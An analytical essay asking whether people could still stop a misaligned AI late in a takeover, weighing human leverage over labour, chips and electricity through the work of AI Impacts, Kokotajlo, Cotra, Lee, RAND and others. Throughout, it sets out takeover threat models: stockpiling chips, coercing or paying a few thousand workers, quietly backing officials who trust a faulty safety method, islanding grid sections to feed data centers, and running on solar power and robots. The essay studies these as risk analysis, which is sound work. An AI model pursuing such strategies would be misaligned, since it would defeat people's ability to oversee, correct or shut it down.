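# Could people still stop a misaligned AI late in a takeover?

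## The claim that people could intervene late, and how to test it

AI systems run on machines that people build, power and repair. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much this protects people from misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would not accept. In the worst case, such systems would take over, meaning they would gain irreversible control over the world's important decisions. Accounts of how long a takeover would last range from an afternoon to decades.

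On one view, people could stop a takeover through most of its course, because the AI would still need electricity, chips and physical work that people could refuse to supply. On the opposing view, this leverage would fade or turn out to be useless well before anyone tried to use it. If people can intervene late, they can rely on releasing AI systems, watching them and correcting mistakes; otherwise, nearly all the safety work has to be done before a dangerous system runs.

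"Late" must mean before the takeover is complete, since a completed takeover is by definition one that people can't reverse. The dispute is about when, between an AI's first moves and its final success, people lose the ability to stop it.

### The claim at its strongest

In its strongest form the claim has five premises:

1. AI needs people. It runs on electricity from a grid that people operate, on chips that people make, and on repairs that people carry out.
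2. Replacing those people is slow. An AI would need robots, factories and power stations of its own, and people would probably notice it building them.
3. AI systems fail visibly while they are still weak, so people get warnings before they face a system that could beat them.
4. The most capable systems run in a small number of very large buildings, which people can find, switch off or destroy.
5. People therefore keep the ability to act until late in a takeover.

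The claim is appealing partly because people would need to keep control of only one essential thing the AI depends on, while the AI would have to end its dependence on people for all of them. Showing that an AI could scatter its computers across thousands of small sites, for example, doesn't show that it could make new chips.

The last line follows from the other four only if somebody sees the warning, understands it, and is willing to shut the AI down while that still works.

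### The case from dependence

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argued in the post "A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself" that a TAI would depend on people and be slow to replace them. (TAI is transformative AI, a system powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, who wrote in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that losing a conflict with a powerful artificial mind looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead "within the same second".

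The post's answer is that an AI could kill everyone and still lose. If everyone died tomorrow, the power stations would have no staff, parts would break, and nobody would make new ones. The chips would also wear out. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator (a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models), last about five to seven years. Each step in making new ones depends on a few key firms, and the steps take place in different parts of the world. Much of the skill is passed between engineers through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI that killed everyone from a starting point like today's would therefore eventually stop running too.

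AI Impacts grants that a very intelligent AI might work out how to do all this alone, but doubts that it could be confident of success without practice. An AI that struck without practice would be risking its whole future on skills it had never tried. Robots with hands as good as human hands would still need practice, since most people have such hands and would still have to learn the particular skills. Practising would mean making semiconductors or maintaining an electric grid, and people can spot those activities far more easily than they can tell whether an AI is deceiving them about its goals.

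An AI might also force or persuade the skilled people to keep working for it. The post is weaker on this possibility, saying only that getting all the necessary people across the world to cooperate seems much harder than persuading a small, chosen group. That may be true if the workers must knowingly side with the AI. But most workers in a supply chain don't know who the final customer is, so an AI that ordered through ordinary companies and paid its bills would have to persuade very few of them.

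AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would care about its own survival because it has to survive to pursue them, while an AI without such goals has less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. It allows for exceptions, since some people kill others and then themselves.

Most of this is compatible with Yudkowsky's view. His sentence describes losing to an AI that can already win, and such an AI would presumably have secured its power supply before it attacked. The AI Impacts argument applies to an AI that attacks too early. It gives an AI that plans ahead a reason to wait, but includes little about what people could do in the meantime.

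Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a different complaint in a comment under the AI Impacts post. He agreed that an AI seeking power would need the Earth to stay habitable for people for more than zero days, and he thought how many more was an interesting question. But he wrote that the post "makes no effort whatsoever" to think from the AI's side. In his view, it often overstates the obstacles by missing obvious partial fixes, and someone who imagined being the AI and really wanted to solve these problems would make that mistake less often.

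The complaint is fair, and a few such fixes are easy to think of. An AI could stockpile spare chips before it moved. It could run only the computers it needed and keep the rest for parts, or keep a few thousand skilled people alive to work for it. None of these steps would make it self-sufficient, meaning able to keep running and copying itself if every human died, but each would reduce what it had to master before it could do without the rest of humanity. A defender of the AI Impacts argument can answer that such preparations take time and leave traces. So the disagreement is about how many people, chips and years the AI would need.

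### Two conclusions that people confuse

If AI Impacts is right on every point, AI still needs some people alive, but people may be unable to stop it.

Dictators have ruled for decades while depending on their subjects for food, fuel and soldiers. A dictator who killed all his subjects would soon starve, but they may still be unable to remove him. Each of them would have to stop work at great personal risk, without knowing whether the others would join in, and many of them live on the regime's wages or believe its newspapers.

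An AI could be in the same position, depending heavily on people who are nowhere near stopping it. Suppose it runs a country's payment system and much of its army's logistics from data centers that ten thousand technicians maintain. Without the technicians, the machines would fail one after another. But the technicians are still working and being paid, the government would be in serious trouble without the AI's services, and nobody has noticed anything wrong.

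People could also still be able to stop an AI that doesn't need them. An AI with its own robots, mines, chip factory and power station wouldn't need people, but if these were all on one island, a few missiles might destroy it.

A source of leverage is something an AI needs, or a place it runs, that people can withhold, switch off or destroy. Formal leverage is people's physical or legal ability to stop an AI, whatever they would lose by doing so. Usable leverage is formal leverage that the people who hold it would actually use, together and in time. The dictator's subjects have a lot of formal leverage but hardly any usable leverage. Facts about grids and chip factories can establish that people have formal leverage. But people could intervene late only if they had usable leverage, and establishing that also requires knowing what they would notice, what they would lose by acting, and whether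 they could agree.

### When the chance is gone

People can lose usable leverage while they still have formal leverage. The point of no return is the time after which they have lost most of their ability to prevent a takeover, whether or not they know it. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the phrase similarly, for the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk, though he says this will probably be a drawn-out loss of influence rather than a single day. He says it might come when an AI builds swarms of microscopic robots, but he thinks it is more likely to come earlier, when the AI goes into use, when its training ends, or even years before that if less advanced systems have already sent things off course.

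He argues against using economic growth to judge how close transformative AI is, but his argument also applies directly to late intervention. To speed up the world economy, AI has to become cheap enough to do many people's jobs, and companies then have to design products and robots, test them and build the factories. Gaining political influence may require much less. A single very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run could effectively control a political faction long before AI was cheap enough to replace ordinary workers.

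Kokotajlo argues that a misaligned AI needs to do even less. It only has to neutralise its opposition, because after that, delay works in its favour. If the AI is misaligned because its developers used a faulty safety method, it has to convince those in power that the method worked and that the people asking for more safeguards are paranoid. Plenty of respected people will presumably be saying so already, so the AI can simply support them.

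He offers European expansion as a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and in his view it was already fairly clear whose culture and people would come to dominate the world. But world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850, so someone relying on economic figures to spot the change would have noticed it about 150 years too late.

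Kokotajlo says that the point of no return could also arrive together with faster growth, or years after it, and he warns against relying on the analogy. His scenarios show that an early point of no return is possible, but not how likely it is. He also does not fully answer the objection that an AI that has merely won an argument can lose it again. Officials who believed that a safety method worked can change their minds after an accident, and they can act on that if they still control the power stations and the army. For the point of no return to come early, the AI has to keep its opponents neutralised for as long as it still depends on people, which could be years.

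### Butler, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The idea that mutual dependence might constrain people more than it constrains machines is older than the computer. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler expanded "Darwin among the Machines", an article he had published in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* in June 1863. A learned writer in the novel argues that machines serve people only if people serve them by stoking, feeding and mending them, and that the machines come to rule through the people who tend them. AI Impacts treats the need for human tenders as a limit on what an AI can do, whereas in Butler's satire that need gives the machines power over people.

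In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines in their place, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species (Turing, 1951). He mentioned the off switch as a concession while making a point about human pride and gave no argument that it would work, so it is easy to make too much of the remark. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a lecture to a Manchester society, he told his audience to expect the machines to take control at some stage, and named *Erewhon* as the model (Turing, 1951).

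Nine years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), stated the problem more exactly in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by arguing that a machine can finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so. Human criticism may therefore come too late to matter, much as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall. One of his examples was a checkers program that learned from experience and could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction.

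Wiener then separated the power to act from the information needed to use it. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body. People in charge of a fast machine can also lack the information they need, since "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner can stop it at any time but goes bankrupt because he does not learn that he should have stopped it until six months of unsaleable bottles have piled up.

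Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Pessimists Archive). A longer extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* gives his reason: apart from the occasional malfunction, any intentions that a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules that the programmer laid down. In a later comment in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel called another of Wiener's papers "level-headed" and contrasted it with the 1960 article.

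The two men were partly arguing about different things. Samuel denied that a machine could want anything of its own, but Wiener's warning applies even if it can't. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked, and the owner's switch works. If Samuel was right, a machine would never hide its purpose or resist, which would remove some of the worst cases. There would still be a delay between a machine's action and its owner's understanding of it.

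### Five questions for every source of leverage

The claim that people could intervene late is too broad to judge as a whole. It is easier to judge one source of leverage at a time, such as electricity or new chips, by asking the same five questions about each. The answers combine more like a product than a sum, because one bad answer can undo four good ones.

1. What does the AI need? The answer has to name an amount and a purpose. An AI that needs every large data center to win a research race may need only a small fraction of them to survive and wait.

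2. How soon would withholding it hurt? The time to effect is the delay between withholding something from an AI and seriously weakening it. A data center without backup power stops as soon as the current does. A refusal to sell new chips works slowly. On the AI Impacts figure of five to seven years, and assuming chips of evenly mixed ages, between a seventh and a fifth of the stock would wear out in the first year. The AI would enter the second with at least 80 percent of its hardware.

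3. Can the AI substitute it? Substitution is the AI's replacement of something people supply with something it controls. What counts is its speed relative to the time to effect. A boycott that bites after three years fails against an AI that can make its own chips in two. An AI that finds other people willing to sell has escaped the boycott as well, though it still depends on people.

4. Would people know in time? They have to learn that something is wrong and which system is behind it, and they have to learn it early enough for the remedy to work. The slower the remedy, the earlier the warning must come. A week's notice may be enough to cut the power and is worth almost nothing to a chip boycott.

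5. Would they act? The people who know may not be the people who hold the switch. Those who hold it may lack the legal authority, may doubt the warning, or may find that switching off costs them more than they are willing to pay. If several countries run the system, a shutdown in one of them may only move the work to another.

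## How many people AI systems still need

Every other source of leverage people have over an AI depends on human labour. People run the power stations, make the chips, replace failed servers and mine the copper for the cables. If machines did all of these jobs, people could still bomb a data centre, but they could no longer stop an AI by refusing to work. The leverage people get from their labour depends on which jobs still need them, how many people those jobs take, and how fast that number is falling.

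### What an AI would have to do alone

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep multiplying without limit after the last person had died. The population includes the AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests how capable AI systems are, published the post in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

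Just to stay switched on, the AIs would need robots to keep repairing, and eventually replace, the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. Making more copies would be easy at first, because the AIs could shrink their programs to fit more on the same hardware. Once they could shrink them no further, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power stations. To keep growing for long, they would also need new materials when the old ones ran short, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage electric grids.

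This is a demanding standard, and people could lose much of their leverage before an AI met it. An AI that only had to outlast its opponents by a few years could run on stockpiled chips and would not need a quartz mine.

The definition also depends on what people have handed over to AI, not just on what AI can do. An AI might know how to run a power station and still fail if the human staff died, because nobody had built robots to do the physical work. Cotra thinks people would hand over the work within a couple of years of AI becoming able to do it. She argues that the AI industry has few regulations and readily adopts new technology, and that AI companies could take over the work of any supplier that automated too slowly. This is more plausible for chip designers than for electric utilities and mines, which have their own regulators and much older equipment.

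In January she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Before that, she expects a period when robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a single threshold that AI either has or hasn't reached. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set out three thresholds that apply to one sector of the economy at a time. Each depends on how much output would fall if people stopped working in that sector.

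Adequacy is the point at which machines alone can first produce anything. Farming hasn't reached it. Cotra guesses that giving up tractors and combine harvesters would cut yields by well over 90 percent. But if every farmer stopped work, the machines would sit idle and output would fall by 100 percent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 percent because most of the output depends on having both farmers and machines. A sector can therefore be highly mechanised while the people in it keep all of their leverage.

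A sector reaches parity when losing its AIs would slow it down more than losing its people. Suppose a laboratory would lose 60 percent of its output without its staff and 70 percent without its AI systems. It would have passed parity, although its staff would still be better at many important tasks. Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its speed. She places this point somewhat beyond parity.

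At supremacy, removing the people would increase output. Her example is chess, where a person paired with a program can still draw against another program, but only by accepting every move their own program suggests, so the person adds cost without improving the play.

Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, their equipment makers, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. She thinks AI is close to adequacy in research. If people stopped doing AI research today, she would expect teams of AI agents to get stuck within weeks, though she wouldn't be shocked if tens of thousands of them, writing very bad code, could make slight progress over several years. She expects AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

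None of this would make AI adequate at producing its own chips and electricity. AI research mostly consists of writing code and running experiments on existing computers. An AI could do all of it while people still replaced failed parts in the data center and repaired turbines at the power station. If those people left, the research would stop once the power failed. AI could therefore reach adequacy, or even supremacy, in research without people immediately losing their leverage over power and chips.

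Cotra answers that AIs that succeeded in research would soon succeed in production too. Having improved themselves that far, they would probably learn new skills, including how to control robots and run a mine, from a tiny fraction of the data that today's systems need. The main remaining work would be "rolling out AI to enough places" and building enough machines for it to operate. Cotra may be right about the skills, but people would still have to staff and supply the rollout, which could take a long time.

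Adequacy in production also falls short of self-sufficiency. If a seventh of all chips wore out each year and the machines alone could replace only a tenth, production would count as adequate even though the stock of chips was shrinking. Supremacy in production would be well past self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

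People may not notice when AI passes adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do the work. The same probably applies to production, since no utility would run without staff for a year to test whether AI could keep the power on.

### When AI might stop needing people

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks self-sufficient AI is much further away. He and Cotra debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026. Cotra again said self-sufficiency was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

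Lee's main reason is that physical technology usually spreads more slowly than people expect. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not widespread. Lee couldn't say exactly why, but suspected a mix of repair costs, the human labour needed for upkeep and thin profits. He also pointed to the driverless taxi company Waymo. By his account, its software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, and outsiders found it very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years before there are 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

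These comparisons are useful but inconclusive. A lunch robot saves a few dollars per trip, but Cotra pointed out that an AI company that can't get enough chips would pay far more to automate the work that limits chip production. Lee wasn't sure that labor was the bottleneck, since much of the difficulty may lie in unwritten know-how.

They also disagreed about why humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra leans towards blaming the software that controls them, which she thinks was also the problem with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quickly. Lee blames the hardware as well, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing looks harder but is easier for a robot, because it is mostly physics. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, raised an argument from the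 roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers may even lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so there would be no data to train a robot on. She also gave the usual reply that other sensors could make up for this, much as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

Researchers could test who is right by having skilled people operate today's robots by remote control. If a person can do a job through the robot, the robot's body is good enough for that job and only the software has to improve.

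Lee conceded that hands might matter less than he had suggested. Very cheap and reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, he said, if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He made no similar concession about reliability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee imagined a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. An AI that needed only a thousand of these robots could keep replacing them, but one with ten million would face about 1.4 million breakdowns a day and would need enough spare parts and repair shops to handle them.

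He also argued that people will still be needed for the jobs left over when machines do nearly everything. For most tasks, he said, a simple machine bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and can do 90 percent of the work, as long as a person brings it the box of parts. He expects automation to reach 95 or 99 percent of many jobs and then stay there for a long time, with people doing the rest. Those people can't all live in one town, because somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If the AI needs a mineral from a particular mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee had earlier made a similar point in his newsletter, Understanding AI, about overhead power lines, delivery trucks and failing servers.

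Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks. AI systems learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad mix of text. She thinks robots will learn physical work the same way once developers train them on a broad enough mix of tasks, and that a robot facing a new job could read the textbook, do the job badly at first and improve. This is the weakest part of her case, because a program can try a coding problem thousands of times at almost no cost, while a robot that does a job badly on a live power line may destroy itself and the line.

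She also thinks AI might not need robots, because a very intelligent system could direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Lee accepted that enough clever AI would probably find something that worked, but thought it could take decades. He said that aircraft beat birds in many respects, but engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that can land on a branch and has a bird's energy efficiency. The two disagree about how fast a superhuman intelligence could invent radically new technology, and evidence from today's robots can't settle that.

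Both forecasts are largely intuition, as Lee more or less admitted when he called his own hard to quantify. They differ less on weaker milestones. Lee agreed that an AI could run a whole society through willing human workers a decade or more before robots could affordably replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't tolerate that.

### What robots can do so far

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would show he was wrong. That rise may have begun. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same figure, while Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, reported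 a lower count of roughly 13,000 from the research firm Omdia. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint data in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Chinese manufacturers accounted for nearly all shipments in the first half of that year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

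Counterpoint's figures add up to about 54,000 humanoids since the start of 2025, which could do only a tiny share of the work that people do. If AI needs at least ten million people, and each robot were as good as a human worker, the robots could replace about half of 1 percent of those people. Working around the clock instead of forty hours a week would raise that to about 2 percent.

Humanoid robots are also nowhere near as good as human workers. Denain and Rivière write that most humanoids can't do much useful work and that most buyers want them for research or marketing. The market research firm IDC (2026) found that more than 85 percent of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) puts 2025 sales for industrial and professional service use at about 7,000, though that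 figure may well include robots that greet visitors.

ITHome describes theme parks, reception desks and shops as the main source of new demand for robots in 2026. One Chinese park operator, Chimelong, is due to have about 1,000 robots from the manufacturer AGIBOT by the end of the year. AGIBOT's robots also load parts and do assembly work in a few factories, and another company's robots have moved from trials to daily use in pharmacies. But most deployments in factories and warehouses are still proof-of-concept tests, and Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

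Shipment figures don't measure how many hours a robot runs before it fails, or how often it succeeds at a task it hasn't practised. Those two measurements would help settle the argument between Cotra and Lee more than any sales count. The limited evidence on reliability favours Lee. According to ITHome, robots working in shops that stay open day and night and keep changing their stock show faults that laboratory tests miss.

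Toyota's experimental robot ELEY moves on wheels and has two-fingered grippers. Minfin's *400 тысяч роботов на заводах Toyota* (2026) reports that it learned to fold T-shirts after about 1,500 repetitions over two weeks. This was a company demonstration of a single task, which a person can learn in a few minutes. Cotra's forecast requires robots to learn far faster than ELEY did.

Other kinds of robot are much more common. For 2025, Denain and Rivière estimate about 570,000 robotic arms, 81,000 four-legged robots, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of which are vacuum cleaners. Toyota has said that it may need about 400,000 robots from 2028. La Opinión explains that most would be ordinary industrial equipment, partly to replace old machinery, though some news reports wrongly described them as humanoids. Such machines can greatly reduce the number of people a factory needs,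 but rarely to zero.

### Counting the people

Humanoids are therefore only a partial guide, because specialised machines may remove most of the work even if nobody builds a good humanoid. In the debate, Cotra proposed a more direct measure: the number of people AI systems can't do without. She wants researchers to record what people and machines do at each step of the whole AI production chain, and to track the number from year to year. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. Lee agreed, but neither had done the count.

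If an AI still needs tens of millions of people, it can't recruit them all in secret or hold them all prisoner. It has to rely on the ordinary economy, where people work because their employers pay them. Any attack that wrecked the economy would also wreck the AI's own supplies, so the AI has a strong reason to keep people alive and working.

If the AI needed 10,000 people, that would be about one person in 800,000, and fewer than many large companies employ. An AI with money could hire them through ordinary firms, and could protect and feed them while everything else collapsed. If it needed only 1,000, it could find enough willing helpers or force enough people to help. Cotra says that once the number is down to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes very important in takeover scenarios. Everyone else could then refuse to work with little effect.

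An AI that needed so few people might also be easier to stop in some ways. A government would first have to find the thousand, but it could then arrest them, or rescue them if they were prisoners. It could also ask them to stop work, which would be much easier than asking ten million people, at least if the thousand were free to answer.

Lee doubts that the number will fall that low for a long time. When Cotra asked whether millions of robots might need only thousands of people to help them, he said no, because of the scattered jobs in mines, forests and crawl spaces. He wasn't sure whether the robots would need one million people or a hundred million. His objection is strongest against an AI that tries to maintain a modern economy. An AI that ran fewer copies of itself, used up existing stocks and let most of the economy shut down would need fewer mines and cables.

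A head count also leaves out how easily the AI could replace each person. A thousand people carrying boxes have almost no leverage if the AI can hire another thousand the next day. A few hundred engineers who alone know how to keep a chip factory running could matter more than a million labourers. The AI also needs far fewer people to get through a month than to get through twenty years, so a useful count would record the skills and the period along with the total.

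### Takeover without extinction

Whether AI could kill everyone depends partly on how many people it still needs. In 2025 RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the work, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

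Researchers have examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI fired every nuclear warhead in the world, of which there are more than 12,000. A combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off. It could also make the Earth uninhabitable by releasing a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases, if it evaded international monitoring.

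Vermeer's team found that an AI would have to meet four requirements to cause human extinction: aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to keep operating without human support. The last requirement is close to Cotra's idea of self-sufficiency. Vermeer includes it because killing everyone would take several steps, and the AI would have to keep working after society had begun to collapse.

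By one of his figures, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 survivors. Whether AI could keep running would depend heavily on how many workers it needed. If it needed tens of millions, it would have less than a tenth of them and would probably fail too. If it needed 10,000, there would be eighty survivors for every job, though the AI would still have to find suitable people and get them to the right places.

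RAND's finding is a good reason to doubt that an AI could kill everyone while it still depended on people. It is much less reassuring about takeover, because the team deliberately excluded outcomes short of extinction, including societal collapse. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while they still needed people for important physical tasks. She also thought an AI might become self-sufficient partly by tricking or forcing people into building what it lacked.

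Human conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. The Dutch army was already losing in May 1940 when German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam. Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next, and the army surrendered within a day. Most of the country's almost nine million people went on working under the occupation. An AI that won in a similar way would still need people to maintain it, but it could take as long as it liked to replace them.

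## Electricity: who can cut it, and how long AI could run without people

Cutting off electricity would affect AI faster than withholding anything else people supply to it. People could do this by refusing to work until the whole grid failed, or by disconnecting only particular data centers. A strike would harm hospitals and homes at least as much as the AI. Targeted disconnection would do far less damage, but it depends on who controls the switch and when the law lets them use it.

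### What keeps a grid running

A power grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to supply almost exactly what customers use, second by second. When customers use more than that, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 cycles a second in North America. If it drops too far, protective equipment disconnects generators to prevent damage. That reduces the supply further, so a local shortage can black out a whole region.

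Operators in control rooms prevent this by telling power stations to produce more or less and by shifting power away from overloaded lines. As a last resort, they cut customers off. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas raised demand for heating and froze power plants that lacked adequate protection against the cold. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how operators had to disconnect customers because the state couldn't generate enough power for all of them.

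The operators also depend on many people outside the control room, who drive the bulldozers that push coal onto a power station's conveyor belt, keep gas pipelines at the right pressure, and repair power lines after storms.

### If everybody stopped work

Some of the most detailed estimates of how long the electricity supply would last unattended come from an answer to a reader's joke question. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una drew on many months spent in power plant control rooms around the world to work out what would happen in the United States and Canada if the staff suddenly disappeared.

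Coal plants would fail early. Their indoor bunkers hold enough coal for about 8 to 24 hours at full output, and power may start to drop after two to four hours. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Gas plants need less attention, and Una had worked at one that ran essentially unattended for three days at a time. But experts expected most gas pipelines to lose pressure within one to three days. Nuclear plants carry fuel for well over a year but would probably shut down for other reasons within a week.

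The table gives Una's estimates for the four main types of power station. The last two rows are rough figures based on ordinary equipment.

| Source | With nobody at work | With staff but no fuel deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many plants | 45 to 60 days, or six months at reduced output |
| Gas | 1 to 3 days | As long as the pipeline keeps its pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A year or more |
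| Hydro | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |
| Solar with batteries | Years, if it can run without the grid | Years |
| A data center's diesel generators | A day or two | A day or two |

The grid would fail sooner than most of the plants connected to it, because each failure puts more strain on the rest. In August 2003, a fairly minor series of events shut down more than 265 power plants within a few hours, even though everybody was at work and trying to stop it. Una guessed that an abandoned grid would have scattered blackouts after four to six hours, and that most of both countries would be dark within a day, apart from a few areas near dams. National Geographic similarly reported that fossil-fuel plants would shut down within 24 hours without a continuous fuel supply.

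These figures are informal, and Una's are old. Coal supplied about half of American electricity when Una wrote and supplies far less now, and control systems have improved. An abandoned grid today might last a few days rather than one. It probably couldn't last for months, because the gas would still run out and nobody would repair the lines.

But an AI might not just let the grid collapse. During the 2003 blackout, operators isolated parts of the system that still worked. One of these islands, in western New York, supplied nearly 6,000 megawatts (MW), about enough for six data centers of 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) each. An AI that controlled the right switches could do the same by cutting off the cities and keeping a few dams connected to a few data centers.

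A small human staff would help it even more. Una thought that operators with enough warning could keep isolated parts of the grid running by cutting off unneeded customers, switching off non-critical alarms and ignoring many safety rules. As the table shows, they could then run coal plants for months and nuclear plants for perhaps a year. The one-day estimate therefore applies to an AI that loses all its workers at once and can't run the equipment itself. An AI that kept even a few thousand power workers, by paying or threatening them, would have much longer.

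### A data center's own backup

Large data centers usually have batteries that carry the servers for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The generators typically have enough fuel on site for a day or two. At a 1 GW site, they would burn about 6 million litres a day, which is about 200 tanker trucks. If people had cut the site off from the grid, they could stop it by blocking the road to fuel deliveries, once the stored fuel ran out.

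An AI that only wanted to survive might make a two-day supply of fuel last around 200 days by switching off 99 percent of the servers. It would lose nearly all its capacity to do research, run companies or control robots, but it would still be running, and people would have to enter the building to shut it down.

Backup power also makes a general blackout a poor way to stop AI. According to *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, landlines would stop at once or within hours, mobile networks would be overloaded and then lose power at their base stations, and internal government networks might last a few days. People would therefore find it harder to coordinate while the data centers were still running on diesel.

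### Could an AI live on solar panels?

Steven Byrnes, who had criticised AI Impacts for overlooking easy fixes, argued about this with a critic in the comments under his post "Foom and Doom". The critic expected that if civilisation collapsed, power grids would fail within days, and robots and chips within weeks or months. The critic concluded, much as AI Impacts had, that an AI that attacked too early would destroy what it needed to keep running.

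Byrnes asked the critic to imagine that everybody died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and operates two robots by remote control. Whenever the robots scavenge another chip and panel, the AI can start a new copy of itself. If one robot breaks, the other repairs it. Solar cells can work for thirty years, so Byrnes asked what would break within weeks or months.

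The critic replied that the power stations would fail, and Byrnes answered that he had chosen solar panels so that the AI wouldn't need power stations. He conceded that home solar systems where he lives shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get round that with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels. The critic then admitted missing that the AI was independent of the grid, and agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

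The arithmetic supports Byrnes on the narrow point. A server with eight modern accelerators uses about 10 kilowatts (kW). Because of night, cloud and low sun, solar panels produce on average about 20 percent of their maximum output, so the server needs about 50 kW of panels. At 200 watts per square metre, they would cover 250 square metres, roughly the size of a tennis court. Running through a 14-hour night would also take about 140 kilowatt-hours of storage, which two large electric car batteries could provide. The server might have to switch off during a week of heavy cloud, but the delay would matter little to an AI with no living opponents.

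By the same calculation, a large data center that used 1 GW would need 5 GW of panels, covering 25 square kilometres even with no space between the rows, and as much storage as 200,000 of those car batteries. At 400 watts per panel, the server would need 125 panels and the data center 12.5 million. If each robot could install a panel every ten minutes, working nonstop, Byrnes's two robots would finish the server's panels in about ten hours and the data center's in about 120 years. They could build more robots, but then the AI's growth would depend on how fast it could make robots rather than on sunlight.

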